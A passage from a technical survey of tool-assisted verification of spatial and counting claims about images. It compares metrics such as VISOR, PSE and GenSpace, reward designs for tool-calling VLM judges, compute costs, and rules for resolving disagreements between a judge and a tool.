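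For a suitcase standing level with the table's feet, the result depends only on r, the ratio of the suitcase's height to the table's height H. The centres differ by H(1 − r)/2 and the minimum offset is 0.1 × H(1 + r), so the suitcase passes only if r is below two thirds. It may still fail a limit on overlap. A suitcase half as tall as the table and 40% as wide covers a fifth of the table's box, so a maximum IoU of 0.1 would rule it out. "On", "in" and "behind" cause the same difficulty, since the boxes usually overlap in correct pictures of these relations.

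Perspective causes errors in the other direction. If two cups stand on a table, one behind the other, the farther one appears higher in the picture, so the program accepts the claim that it is above the nearer one, although both are at the same height. GenEval avoids this problem because its annotators had to judge positions on the flat picture, but people who describe a photo usually mean positions in the scene.

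Large or irregular objects are another problem, because their centres may be a poor guide to where most people would place them. Rezaei and colleagues show a picture of a dog and a spreading tree. The branches shift the centre of the tree's box, so VISOR wrongly accepts that the dog is to the right of the tree. Using the centre of the tree's actual pixels doesn't help, because the dog's centre is still 12 pixels further right. In another picture, a chair is directly below a TV, but VISOR accepts "left of" because the chair's centre is 5 pixels further left. GenEval's minimum offset would prevent this error if the chair and the TV have a combined width of more than about 50 pixels.

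### Comparing pixels instead of centres

Rezaei and colleagues' own metric, PSE, takes the shape of each object into account. A segmenter marks the pixels of both objects. PSE then uses the probability that a random pixel of one object lies further in the claimed direction than a random pixel of the other. For "A is to the right of B":

PSE = P(pixel of A is right of pixel of B) − P(pixel of A is left of pixel of B)

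Negative results count as 0. The score is 1 if all of A is to the right of all of B, and near 0 if A is centred on B. For a yes-or-no verdict, Rezaei and colleagues accept the relation if the score is 0.5 or higher.

If the cup and the laptop fill their boxes completely, a random cup pixel is to the left of a random laptop pixel with probability 0.98, which gives "left of" a score of 0.96. The cup pixel is above the laptop pixel with probability 0.73 and below it with probability 0.27, which gives "above" a score of 0.45. PSE therefore accepts "left of" and narrowly rejects "above".

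It also accepts the suitcase. Suppose the tabletop is 30 pixels thick and two legs are visible, each 15 pixels wide. The tabletop then makes up 60% of the table's pixels, and all of it is above the suitcase. A random suitcase pixel is below a random table pixel with probability 0.84, which gives a score of 0.69. The empty space between the legs no longer counts as part of the table.

To compare PSE with older metrics, three people rated 2,000 generated images as correct, wrong in the relation or missing an object. The correlation between metric and ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.551 for VISOR and 0.778 for PSE. On a harder subset, in which objects hid more of each other, it rose from 0.241 to 0.582. The published yes-or-no results also allow a calculation of misses and false alarms:

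| Metric | Incorrect images accepted (misses) | Correct images rejected (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISOR | 29% | 13% | 76.5% |
| T2I-CompBench | 2% | 67% | 74.7% |
| PSE | 6% | 21% | 88.9% |

(This assumes that the paper's columns for precision and recall are swapped. Only then do all its rows imply the same share of correct images, about 36%, and fit its description of VISOR as too optimistic.)

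VISOR and T2I-CompBench are almost equally accurate but make opposite kinds of errors. PSE rejects most of the incorrect images that VISOR accepts, but it also rejects more of the correct ones. Some of these wrong rejections are due to undetected objects. PSE uses Grounded-SAM, which combines Grounding DINO with a segmenter. Grounded-SAM failed to find 5.8% of the objects that people had marked as present. If its misses are independent, it would fail to find at least one object in about 11% of pictures that contain two.

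The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using pixels, because PSE's threshold of 0.5 also acts as a kind of minimum offset, which VISOR lacks, and the comparison doesn't include GenEval's rule. A better detector is a less likely explanation for the drop in misses. OWL-ViT overlooked 11% of objects, but detecting more of them would make VISOR accept more images, including wrong ones.

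Rezaei and colleagues also damaged the segmenter's output to see how sensitive PSE is. Deleting 80% of the marked pixels at random changed the average score only from 29.39 to 29.37 on a scale of 100, as expected, since the remaining pixels have nearly the same distribution. Real segmentation errors are seldom random, and marking the suitcase as part of the table would change the score much more.

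### Depth

Most claims that use "in front of" or "behind" are about distance from the camera, which 2D boxes and masks don't include. A depth model such as Depth Anything estimates this distance for every pixel of a single picture. The program can then compare the two objects' median depths, or apply PSE to the depths of their pixels.

The program should take each object's depth from its mask rather than its box. Suppose a dog stands 2 metres from the camera, in front of a sofa at 3 metres, and half of the dog's box shows a wall at 5 metres. The average depth in the box is 3.5 metres, so the program would put the dog behind the sofa.

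Depth claims are also sensitive to small errors when the objects are at similar depths. If the dog is at 2.0 metres, the sofa is at 2.4, and each estimate is typically off by 10%, the order comes out wrong about 10% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, but a depth model often gets the scale of the whole scene wrong, which doesn't change the order of the objects. Scale errors do affect claims about distance, such as "the chairs are two metres apart".

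For distances like this, the program also needs the camera's focal length, because the same scene looks wider or narrower through different lenses. It converts each pixel into a point in space with the formula

sideways position = pixels from the image centre × depth / focal length in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 300 pixels to the right of the centre and 2 metres away is 0.6 metres to the right. If the focal length is wrongly estimated as 800 pixels, the calculated distance is 0.75 metres. This error stretches all sideways distances at the same depth by the same factor, so it changes measurements but seldom reverses "left" and "right".

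### Whose left?

"Left" can mean the viewer's left or an object's own left, depending on the claim's reference frame. If a dog faces the viewer, a ball on the dog's left is on the right of the picture. "In front of" is ambiguous in the same way. In a photo of a car from behind, a bicycle next to the car's bonnet is in front of the car in the car's frame but behind it in the camera's.

To check a claim from the object's viewpoint, the program needs to know which way the object faces. Let dx be how far the ball is to the viewer's right of the dog, and dz how much further away it is. The dog's facing direction has two parts, f_x towards the viewer's right and f_z away from the viewer. The ball's distance to the dog's left is then

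dz × f_x − dx × f_z

with a negative result if the ball is on the dog's right. For a ball 1 metre to the viewer's right of the dog at the same depth, dx is 1 and dz is 0:

| The dog faces | f_x, f_z | Result | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer | 0, −1 | 1 | To the dog's left |
| Away from the viewer | 0, 1 | −1 | To the dog's right |
| The viewer's right | 1, 0 | 0 | Directly in front of the dog |

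A 30-degree error in orientation does little harm here, since it only lowers the first result from 1 to 0.87. But mistaking the dog's front for its back reverses the verdict. Some objects, such as a round stool, have no front, so only the viewer's frame makes sense for them.

Claims about left and right often don't specify whose left or right they mean. "To the dog's left" clearly means the dog's own left, while "to the left of the dog" usually means the viewer's. When the LLM splits an answer into claims, it should record the frame of reference for each one. If the wording is ambiguous, the program can check both frames and give a verdict only if the results agree. They agree when the dog faces away from the camera, because its left is then the same as the viewer's.

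### GenSpace

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GenSpace*, combine these tools to test how well generated and edited pictures follow spatial instructions. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Grounded-SAM finds and segments the objects. If one is missing, the picture scores 0.
2. Depth Anything estimates the distance to each pixel in metres.
3. Orient Anything estimates which way each object faces.
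4. Two further models, WildCamera and PerspectiveFields, estimate the camera's properties.
5. The program converts the pixels into points in space and compares the result with the instruction.

A relation scores 100 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An orientation scores 100 if it is within 30 degrees of the target, then falls steadily to 0 at 45 degrees. A distance scores 100 if its error is at most 33%, then falls to 0 at 44%. If an instruction has several conditions, the program multiplies their scores.

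Wang, Xu and colleagues then compared the pipeline with VLM judges on 900 pictures, 100 for each of nine kinds of instruction. Three annotators labelled the pictures as correct, partially correct or incorrect, in roughly equal numbers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table shows how often each judge gave the same label as people:

| Instruction about | Tool pipeline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
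|---|---|---|---|
| Side from which the camera sees an object | 87% | 58% | 45% |
| Direction an object faces | 86% | 56% | 53% |
| Camera's side in a scene with two objects | 86% | 54% | 54% |
| Relation from the camera's viewpoint | 96% | 76% | 92% |
| Relation from an object's viewpoint | 73% | 50% | 45% |
| Arrangement such as "back to back" | 56% | 48% | 44% |
| Size | 65% | 67% | 52% |
| Distance between objects | 71% | 47% | 69% |
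| Distance from the camera | 66% | 52% | 48% |
| Average | 76.22% | 56.44% | 55.78% |

GPT-4o averaged 53.22%. With only 100 pictures in each row, differences of a few points mean little. The pipeline's advantage is largest where object orientation matters. Without tools, o3 did nearly as well as the pipeline on relations from the camera's viewpoint, which are the most common in ordinary descriptions. The pipeline was wrong on more than a quarter of the relations from an object's viewpoint and on almost half of the arrangements.

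The scoring probably makes the VLMs look worse than they are. They gave each picture a score from 0 to 100, and Wang, Xu and colleagues counted only 100 as "correct" and only 0 as "incorrect". A VLM that gave a correct picture 95 was marked wrong, because 95 counted as "partially correct". This favours the pipeline, which gives exactly 100 to everything within the tolerance and exactly 0 to everything far outside it. A fairer test would have asked the VLMs to choose one of the three labels, or set the cut-offs for their scores on a separate sample.

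### VLM judges on easier questions

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Everything in Its Place*, found much better agreement between VLM judges and people. Their benchmark, SpatialGenEval, has 1,230 prompts of about 60 words, each with ten multiple-choice questions about the resulting picture. The judge receives the picture and the questions but not the prompt, and it can answer "None" if no option fits. Five people answered the same questions about 200 pictures from Qwen-Image. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy against these human answers:

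| Questions about | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their attributes | 91.0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| Position, orientation and layout | 81.5% | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Comparison, closeness and occlusion | 78.2% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Motion, and cause and effect | 86.0% | 84.8% | 83.3% |
| Overall | 84.2% | 80.4% | 78.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with people 84% of the time on SpatialGenEval and 56% on GenSpace. Part of the gap arises because SpatialGenEval's overall figure includes questions about objects, colours and events, which are easier for VLMs than spatial relations. A third of GenSpace's pictures test sizes and distances, some in metres, and many of the others test viewpoint or orientation. Choosing among written options is also easier than giving a picture a score that must be exactly 0 or 100.

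The tests also use different measures. SpatialGenEval uses balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on each class so that a common class doesn't dominate the result. With two classes, such as pictures that match the prompt and pictures that don't, guessing scores 50%, compared with about 33% in GenSpace. One way to allow for this is to divide a judge's margin over guessing by the margin a perfect judge would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores (76 − 33) / (100 − 33) = 64% on relations from the camera's viewpoint in GenSpace. On SpatialGenEval's questions about position, orientation and layout, it scores (81.5 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 63%, assuming two classes. The two tests are therefore more consistent than they appear from their headline figures, at least for simple relations.

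SpatialGenEval didn't include a tool pipeline, so it can't show whether tools would beat VLMs on its questions. Its results do show that VLM judges need help with comparison, closeness and occlusion, where they agree least with people. None of the 23 image generators in the main ranking scored above 34% on comparison or occlusion, where random answers would score about 20%. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute these low scores to the generators, but the judges are so unreliable here that some of the rejected pictures were probably correct.

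All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer VLMs may well be better at taking another viewpoint. The best of these judges were already nearly as accurate as the tools on "left of" or "above" from the viewer's position. In these cases, code helps mainly by applying the same rule every time and giving a reason that a person can check. Code remains more useful for relations that depend on an object's orientation, if that orientation is correct.

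### How a wrong input becomes a wrong verdict

Correct code can still produce a wrong verdict if a single input is wrong. Each claim in this table is true, and the code rejects all three:

| Claim | Wrong input | What the code calculates |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup is to the left of the laptop" | The detector overlooks the laptop and labels a black book at (10, 220, 90, 300) as one | The cup's centre is at 140 and the book's at 50, so the cup is to the right |
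| "The dog is in front of the sofa" | The depth model puts the dog at 3.1 metres instead of 2.4 | The sofa is at 2.8 metres, so the dog is behind it |
| "The ball is to the dog's left" | The LLM shortens the claim to "the ball is left of the dog", and the dog faces the viewer | The ball is on the right of the picture, so the claim is false |

The same inputs would also make the code accept the opposite claims, such as "the cup is to the right of the laptop". Left and right are the only two possible answers, so an input that reverses the relation causes both a false alarm on the true claim and a miss on the false one. With counts, by contrast, a detector's errors mostly cause false alarms.

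Errors in the reference frame are especially troublesome because image generators make them too. In tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 95 out of 100 for drawing relations from the camera's viewpoint, but only 21 for drawing them from an object's. It tends to draw objects facing the viewer and then place things on the viewer's left instead of the object's. A program that compares 2D bounding boxes makes the same mistake, so it accepts these pictures and rejects correct ones.

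If the detector can't find the laptop, the program can't check where the cup is relative to it. GenSpace gives a score of 0 when an object isn't detected, which is reasonable if a generated picture really lacks the object, but also penalises pictures in which the detector missed it. For an answer about a photo, it is better to check separately whether the laptop is there, and leave the relation unchecked until something finds it.

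The program can detect some fragile verdicts by repeating the calculation with slightly different inputs. If the dog's estimated depth drops by 10%, from 3.1 to 2.79 metres, the dog is in front of the sofa, which is at 2.8 metres, so the program should report the claim as unchecked. This doesn't help with the book, because it is still not a laptop when its box moves slightly. But anyone who sees the two labelled boxes on the picture can easily spot that error. GenEval's program already stores a reason with each verdict, and a spatial check should also store the boxes, depths and directions. The error about the ball is visible only if the pipeline has kept the claim's original wording.

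## Deciding when to call a tool, and what the calls cost

A detector can check a count in a tenth of a second, while a complete search for a road sign may take 25 crops. Either check can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. A pipeline therefore needs a policy for when to call tools. It can check every claim of a given type, such as every count, or only the claims the judge seems unsure about. Developers can also train the judge to decide when to call a tool.

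### When a call is worth making

Ma and colleagues split the effect of offering a VLM a zoom tool into four parts. Calling the tool corrects some wrong answers and makes some right answers wrong. The tool's description in the prompt also has both effects when the model doesn't call the tool.

Leaving the description aside, let e be the share of verdicts that a judge gets wrong by itself, g the share of those that the tool corrects, and h the share of correct verdicts that the tool spoils. Checking every claim then changes the judge's accuracy by

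e × g − (1 − e) × h

Calling a tool improves accuracy only if the judge's error rate e is greater than h / (g + h), where g is the share of wrong verdicts the tool corrects and h is the share of right verdicts it spoils. If a tool corrects 60% of the wrong verdicts and spoils 10% of the right ones, it helps only with the kinds of claims that the judge gets wrong more than 14% of the time. A judge that gets 30% of counts and 5% of colours wrong should then use the tool for counts but not for colours.

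This supports deciding by claim type whether to call a tool, as Pelican and Kestrel do. The number of tool calls is predictable, and developers can measure e, g and h for each type of claim on a sample with known answers. The policy also works when the judge can't detect its own errors. Its drawback is that most calls go to claims the judge had already got right, where the tool can't correct an error but can introduce one.

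### Checking only when the judge is unsure

If a judge's doubts coincide with its errors, checking only the doubtful claims can be both cheaper and more accurate. Suppose a judge is wrong about 200 of 1,000 claims, and the tool again corrects 60% and spoils 10%:

| Claims checked | Calls | Wrong verdicts among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
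| Doubtful ones, if doubts often coincide with errors | 300 | 120 | 72 | 18 | 146 |
| Doubtful ones, if doubts are random | 300 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 188 |
| Doubtful ones, if the judge mostly doubts correct verdicts | 300 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 216 |

The case in the last row is a real danger with subjects like the five-legged puma. A judge biased toward answering four legs will probably report four on every attempt with apparent certainty, so the pipeline never calls the detector.

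*UI-Zoomer* (2026) helps a VLM find the right place to click in a screenshot by zooming in when the VLM seems uncertain. The VLM predicts the target's position several times (eight in the published examples), and the program zooms in only if the predictions disagree or the VLM assigns them low probability. The size of the crop also depends on how far apart the predictions are. This improved results by up to 13.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, one of three benchmarks. The method suits clicking because an uncertain VLM tends to scatter its predictions. It would work less well for judges with systematic errors, because their answers would agree even when they were wrong.

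Another signal is the probability that the model assigned to its own output. *TAPS* (2025) uses it with text-only models, which call a tool when their confidence falls below a threshold chosen on separate data. The best of three uncertainty measures had a correlation of about −0.45 with answer quality, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in quality. *SIEVES* (2026) notes that companies don't expose such internal values for their leading models, and instead trains a separate model to score an answer from its visible reasoning and crops.

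One can also ask the judge how sure it is. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of asking GPT-4o mini for its confidence on 500 images. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of the confidence estimates varied much more. Asking for a score gave the lowest rate of false confidence (2.1%), while asking for a probability gave the best match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The wording of the question therefore needs testing before a pipeline relies on the answers.

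For a search with several zoom steps, *Zoom Consistency* (2026) suggests stopping when successive steps return consistent results. This check needs no extra tool calls because the program already has both results. But it is a proposal for future use, and two steps can both return the same wrong object.

### A judge that chooses its own tools

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, trained a judge to decide when to call a tool. Their work appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The judge is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and has three kinds of tools: one crops and enlarges part of an image, two fetch pages from long documents, and 19 check the text of an answer for things like its word count. It works in a loop:

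1. Think: the judge reasons in text about what it needs to check.
2. Act: it calls one tool or gives its verdict.
3. Observe: the program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the loop starts again.

In one example, two answers give different postcodes for a complaint form. The untrained model reads an address that isn't for complaints and picks the wrong answer. ARM-Thinker searches the document for the address, receives five pages, finds the right postcode on page 5 and picks the correct answer.

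The judge crops an image by naming it and giving the corners of a box in whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, whatever the image's size. In a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, one unit is 4 pixels across and 3 pixels down. According to the supplement to *ARM-Thinker*, the program rejects impossible boxes, keeps the rest inside the image and expands any box with a side shorter than 28 pixels. It may also double the width and height of very small crops. Each crop gets its own name, so the judge can crop it again. If the judge names an image that doesn't exist, the error message lists the available ones.

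Ding and colleagues first trained the judge on examples to imitate. They took questions with known answers and had GPT-4o mini write plausible wrong ones. Stronger VLMs then judged the pairs using the tools, and the researchers kept the transcripts in which the verdict was correct and the tool calls succeeded. About 4,000 of these examples involved zooming, against roughly 40,000 ordinary comparisons without tools. They also claim that the judge learned to use tools without explicit supervision, which is hard to reconcile with training it on these transcripts.

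### The two-stage reward

After the imitation stage, Ding and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO in two stages. The first encourages it to try the tools:

reward = R_format + R_try, if the judge called a tool

reward = R_format, if it did not

R_format rewards the correct output format. The second stage adds R_answer for a correct verdict and R_success for a correct verdict with a successful tool call:

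| Verdict | Tool use | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one call | R_format + R_try |
| Correct | No successful call | R_format + R_answer |
| Correct | At least one successful call | R_format + R_answer + R_success |

(The published formula omits wrong verdicts without a call, which presumably earn only R_format.)

Ding and colleagues describe R_success as credit for calls that contribute directly to a correct verdict, but the formula as written requires only a successful call and a correct verdict. A judge that would reach the correct verdict without the tool can therefore earn the bonus by making an unnecessary crop. TACO avoids this by comparing the answers before and after the call.

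Making the bonus smaller doesn't fully solve the problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts all reach the correct verdict, and two of them used a crop. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards might be 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1. Their mean is 1.15 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with a crop get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 0.5 gives the same advantages. Ding and colleagues reduce the number of such groups by removing questions that the base model answered correctly five times out of five, but these groups will become more common as the judge improves.

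They compared this reward with two simpler ones. A judge rewarded only for format and accuracy made about 0.7 calls per question and reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding a fixed bonus for calling a tool raised calls to about 1.15 and accuracy to 78.5%. The two-stage reward gave the highest accuracy, and calls levelled off at about 1.12.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the fixed bonus leads to overuse. The final difference is only three calls per hundred questions, so their main evidence is that calls kept rising under the fixed bonus but levelled off under their own reward. That reward is the same for one call as for several, which may explain why the average settled near one. Ma and colleagues also found that a simple bonus mainly changed how often the model called the tool, without lasting progress on the hard questions.

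Judges can also learn to call tools too rarely. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. The model made no call on 271 of them and should have zoomed in on most of those, so missed calls probably account for about 60% of the 370 failures.

### ARMBench-VL, and the effect of training without tools

Ding and colleagues also built ARMBench-VL, a benchmark for judges with tools. Its 1,499 questions fall into three groups: 550 about small details in images, 460 about long documents and 489 about whether an answer follows its instructions. For the first two groups, Qwen3-VL-235B expanded the known answers and wrote wrong answers of similar style and length. The judge usually chooses between two answers, sometimes among four, and in the third group it accepts or rejects a single answer.

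The team tested both the base model and the trained judge with and without tools:

| Benchmark | Base model, no tools | Base model with tools | ARM-Thinker, no tools | ARM-Thinker with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| V* Bench | 75.4% | 50.3% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 73.7% |

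On ARMBench-VL, the tools account for 5.4 of the 18.5 points gained, and the other 13.1 remain when the tools are switched off. On the other three benchmarks, the tools account for about a third of the gain. Without tools, the trained judge is still clearly better than the base model on all four benchmarks, though Ding and colleagues call it "comparable".

The base model's 46.1% is no better than guessing, which would average about 49% if every pair offers two choices. Some of the later gain may come from learning to recognise machine-written wrong answers, since both the training data and the benchmark contain them. Running the judge without the images would test this.

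The 5.4-point gain from the tools is an average over all three groups, so it doesn't show how much zooming helped with images. In total, the judge's score rose from 51.8% to 67.6% on image details, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. It rose from 45.4% to 73.8% on instructions, where the tools check text, but reached only 52.4% on documents, which is close to guessing.

ARM-Thinker scored 67.8% overall on VL-RewardBench, two points above GPT-4o. On the benchmark's pairs about visual errors, it scored 72.0%, while UnifiedReward-7B, a reward model without tools, scored 78.4%. A judge can therefore do quite well on these comparisons without tools, at least when the details are large enough to see.

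### Why untrained models get worse with tools

The base model lost 25 points on V* Bench when it received tools. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026) reports another test in which the same model fell from 72.3% to 15.7%. The lower score is below chance on V* Bench's multiple-choice questions, so many replies probably contained no valid answer. The difference between the two tests suggests that the size of the drop depends on the prompt and on how the program handles faulty calls.

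Describing a tool in the prompt may hurt performance even when the model can't use it. When Ma and colleagues described the zoom tool but blocked all calls, Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.8 points, almost as much as it lost with a working tool. Qwen3-VL, which benefits from a working tool, lost 13.0 points, probably because it had learned to rely on the crops the tool returns.

Helm and Gurevych also compared training with and without a tool. Ordinary reinforcement learning without zoom raised the average on four benchmarks from 57.6% to 72.6%. Their own method adds a reward for useful crops. When an answer is correct, the program replaces the crop with a wrong one nearby and calculates how probable the text the model wrote next would have been. The reward is high if that text is much more probable with the real crop. A model trained this way scored 75.4% with zoom and 73.7% without it. Here too, the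 tool mattered much less than the training, though further training raised the score with zoom to 77.1%.

A judge that chooses its own tools therefore needs training, and a fair test compares it with a judge that had the same training but no tools.

### Rewarding fewer calls

In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a judge to make as few tool calls as possible. The judge checks claims about scientific papers against tables, charts and other figures. It can read one row or column of a table, have a stronger vision-language model convert a chart into text, or zoom in on part of a figure.

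During GRPO training, the program finds the correct attempt in each group with the fewest tool calls, n. It then multiplies the main part of every attempt's reward by a coefficient c. For an attempt with m calls,

c = cos(mπ / (2m + 5)), if n = 0

c = sin(mπ / (m + n)), if n > 0

| Fewest calls in a correct attempt | No calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
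| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

If one attempt succeeded without a tool, a correct attempt with one call keeps 90% of its reward. For example, if four attempts are correct and two of them used one crop each, those two get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1. ARM-Thinker's reward does the reverse. Other terms penalise faulty calls and very long replies.

This encourages the judge to make fewer calls, but it can also reward lucky guesses. ToolSciVer's verdicts are either "supported" or "refuted", so some attempts that make no calls (n = 0) will be right by chance. The penalty for one call is mild, so a call still raises the expected reward if it improves accuracy enough. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time without a call gains from one only if it raises its accuracy above about 89%.

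The coefficient reduced tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and the average reply from 2,760 to 1,362 tokens. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on the SciVer benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on MuSciClaims. The prompt encouraged tool use in both versions, so the reductions may be smaller under an ordinary prompt.

Giving models the same tools without training had mixed results. On SciVer, it lowered accuracy for four of five models and left the fifth unchanged, but on MuSciClaims three of the five improved, one of them by almost 11 points. In a sample of 300 claims, one of the models found the relevant evidence 83.0% of the time without tools, 83.3% with tools but no training, and 90.0% after training.

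Training improved more than the model's choice of tools. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model a written statement of the correct evidence, without images or tools, its accuracy was 60.3% before training and 71.7% after. ToolSciVer doesn't always beat other trained methods. With Qwen3.5-9B on SciVer, it scored 80.0%, while the more general OpenThinkIMG scored 84.4%. These results are for scientific figures and may differ for photos, which have no rows or axes to guide the choice of tool.

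### MJ1, a judge without outside tools

If training accounts for most of the improvement, a judge might do without tools altogether. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, take this approach. They start from evidence that VLMs pay less and less attention to the image as their reply gets longer. A judge that reasons at length before giving a score may hardly use the image by the end. MJ1 therefore has to describe the images first:

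1. It writes down what it observes in each image.
2. It lists the claims in both answers.
3. It compares each claim with its observations.
4. It evaluates both answers against the criteria for the task.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, without ties.

Kumar and colleagues train the judge by imitation and then with GRPO, using rewards for format, correct preferences and consistency. To test consistency, the program swaps the two answers and the notes about them, then has the judge repeat the last two steps. The judge should still prefer the same answer, now in the other position. Before they added this reward, the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was correct equally often. Afterwards, it chose them almost equally often.

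MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which has 4,000 comparisons, mostly about generated or edited images. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scored 58.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%. MJ1 has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it needs little compute for its size. Its small lead over Gemini could be chance, and Gemini was ahead in two of the four categories. MJ1's lead was largest on images generated from prompts, where it scored 80.2% and Gemini scored 74.4%.

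The five steps alone explain only a little of the gain. When Kumar and colleagues gave them to the untrained base model as a prompt, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, with 500 comparisons for each task. The second difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement must come from training, but the published results don't show how much of that is due to the consistency reward.

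Kumar and colleagues also replaced the images with a grey square or with images from other questions. The untrained model's accuracy fell close to chance in both cases, so its verdicts depend on the images. But a judge can use an image and still misread it. If MJ1 observes four legs on a five-legged puma, it will confirm the false claim "the dog-sized cat has four legs" in step 3, and swapping the answers won't reveal the error. An outside detector could supply the counts for MJ1's observations, with the other steps unchanged.

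The published scores don't show whether ARM-Thinker or MJ1 is the better approach, because the two judges have different base models and their developers tested them on different benchmarks. MJ1 seems well suited to choosing the better of two images, where many visible qualities matter. The case for using tools is stronger when the verdict depends on one small detail or an exact number.

### What the calls cost

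Published costs come in different units, since some papers give times and others only the number of calls:

| Step | Reported cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One detector call | About 0.1 seconds | GroundCount, with YOLOv13x |
| One segmenter call | 0.03 seconds on a fast GPU | SAM 3, with over 100 objects in the image |
| One VLM answer | 7 to 40 seconds | GroundCount, with small open models |
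| Spatial check in three dimensions | Five tools per picture, one of them a depth model | GenSpace |
| Zooming by a trained VLM | 0.8 to 5.5 calls per question | Pixel Reasoner, DeepEyes and Mini-o3 |
| Judging with optional tools | About 1.12 calls per question | Ding and colleagues |
| Checking a scientific claim | 0.74 calls and 1,362 tokens | Zhou and colleagues |
| Measuring doubt by disagreement | Eight predictions in the published examples | *UI-Zoomer* |
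| Splitting an answer, writing tool queries and giving verdicts | At least three VLM calls per answer | UNIHD |

The times depend on hardware, so developers should measure them on their own machines, including the time for the depth model.

As an illustration, take 1,000 answers with one claim each to check, and assume that a VLM needs 1 second per crop or prediction. All calls run one after another:

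| Method | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One detector call per answer | 1,000 × 0.1 s | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| VLM with 1.12 crops per answer | 1,120 × 1 s | 19 minutes |
| Detector on 25 crops per answer | 25,000 × 0.1 s | 42 minutes |
| VLM on 25 crops per answer | 25,000 × 1 s | 6 hours 57 minutes |
| Eight predictions per answer, then 25 crops for the 30% in doubt | 8,000 × 1 s + 7,500 × 1 s | 4 hours 18 minutes |

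A VLM that reasons before it answers will probably take longer than one second per crop. At 7 seconds per crop, the full search would take two days. Splitting the work across several GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

Running the detector on every count is much faster than first checking whether the judge is unsure. That check needs eight extra predictions, which take 8 seconds per answer, while the detector takes 0.1 seconds. If the detector turns too many correct verdicts into wrong ones, a better threshold will help more than calling it less often.

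Selective calling matters most for long searches with a VLM. Even there, measuring doubt has to take little compute, as it does when the judge gives a score with its verdict. Although a trained judge takes only 19 minutes, one crop can't confirm that a sign is absent. For claims of absence, a pipeline can run the detector on all 25 crops and show the VLM only those with a possible sign. If that leaves two crops per answer, the VLM adds 33 minutes to the detector's 42. The detector's threshold should be low here, because the VLM can reject false detections but can't recover signs that the detector missed.

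## Settling disagreements between the judge and the tool

If a judge accepts the claim "there are three cups" and the detector finds only two, the pipeline needs a rule for the final verdict. There are six common options:

1. The tool overrules the judge.
2. The judge receives the tool's output as evidence and decides again.
3. The pipeline rejects the claim if either of them objects.
4. It rejects the claim only if both object.
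5. A second tool decides.
6. A person decides.

### The rules applied to 1,000 claims

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false. The judge misses 40% of the false claims and rejects 10% of the true ones, while the tool misses 25% and rejects 15%. If their errors are independent, the claims divide like this:

| Judge | Tool | False claims | True claims | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 20 | 612 | 3% |
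| Rejects | Accepts | 30 | 68 | 31% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 60 | 108 | 36% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 90 | 12 | 88% |

The judge and the tool disagree on 266 claims, and the rules differ only in how they treat these claims. The next table assumes that the second tool has the same error rates as the first and is independent of both the first tool and the judge, and that the person is always right.

| Rule | False claims caught | False alarms | Wrong verdicts |
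|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| Tool overrules | 150 | 120 | 170 |
| Reject if either objects | 180 | 188 | 208 |
| Reject only if both object | 90 | 12 | 122 |
| Second tool decides disagreements | about 158 | about 38 | about 80 |
| Person decides disagreements | 180 | 12 | 32 |

Among the rules that need no further check, "both" makes the fewest errors, although it catches only 90 of the 200 false claims. True claims are four times as common here, so a claim with only one objection is still more likely to be true than false. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, "either" would make about 168 errors and "both" about 283.

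The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. "Either" catches 90 more false claims than "both" but raises 176 more false alarms, so it is worth using if a miss does at least twice as much harm as a false alarm.

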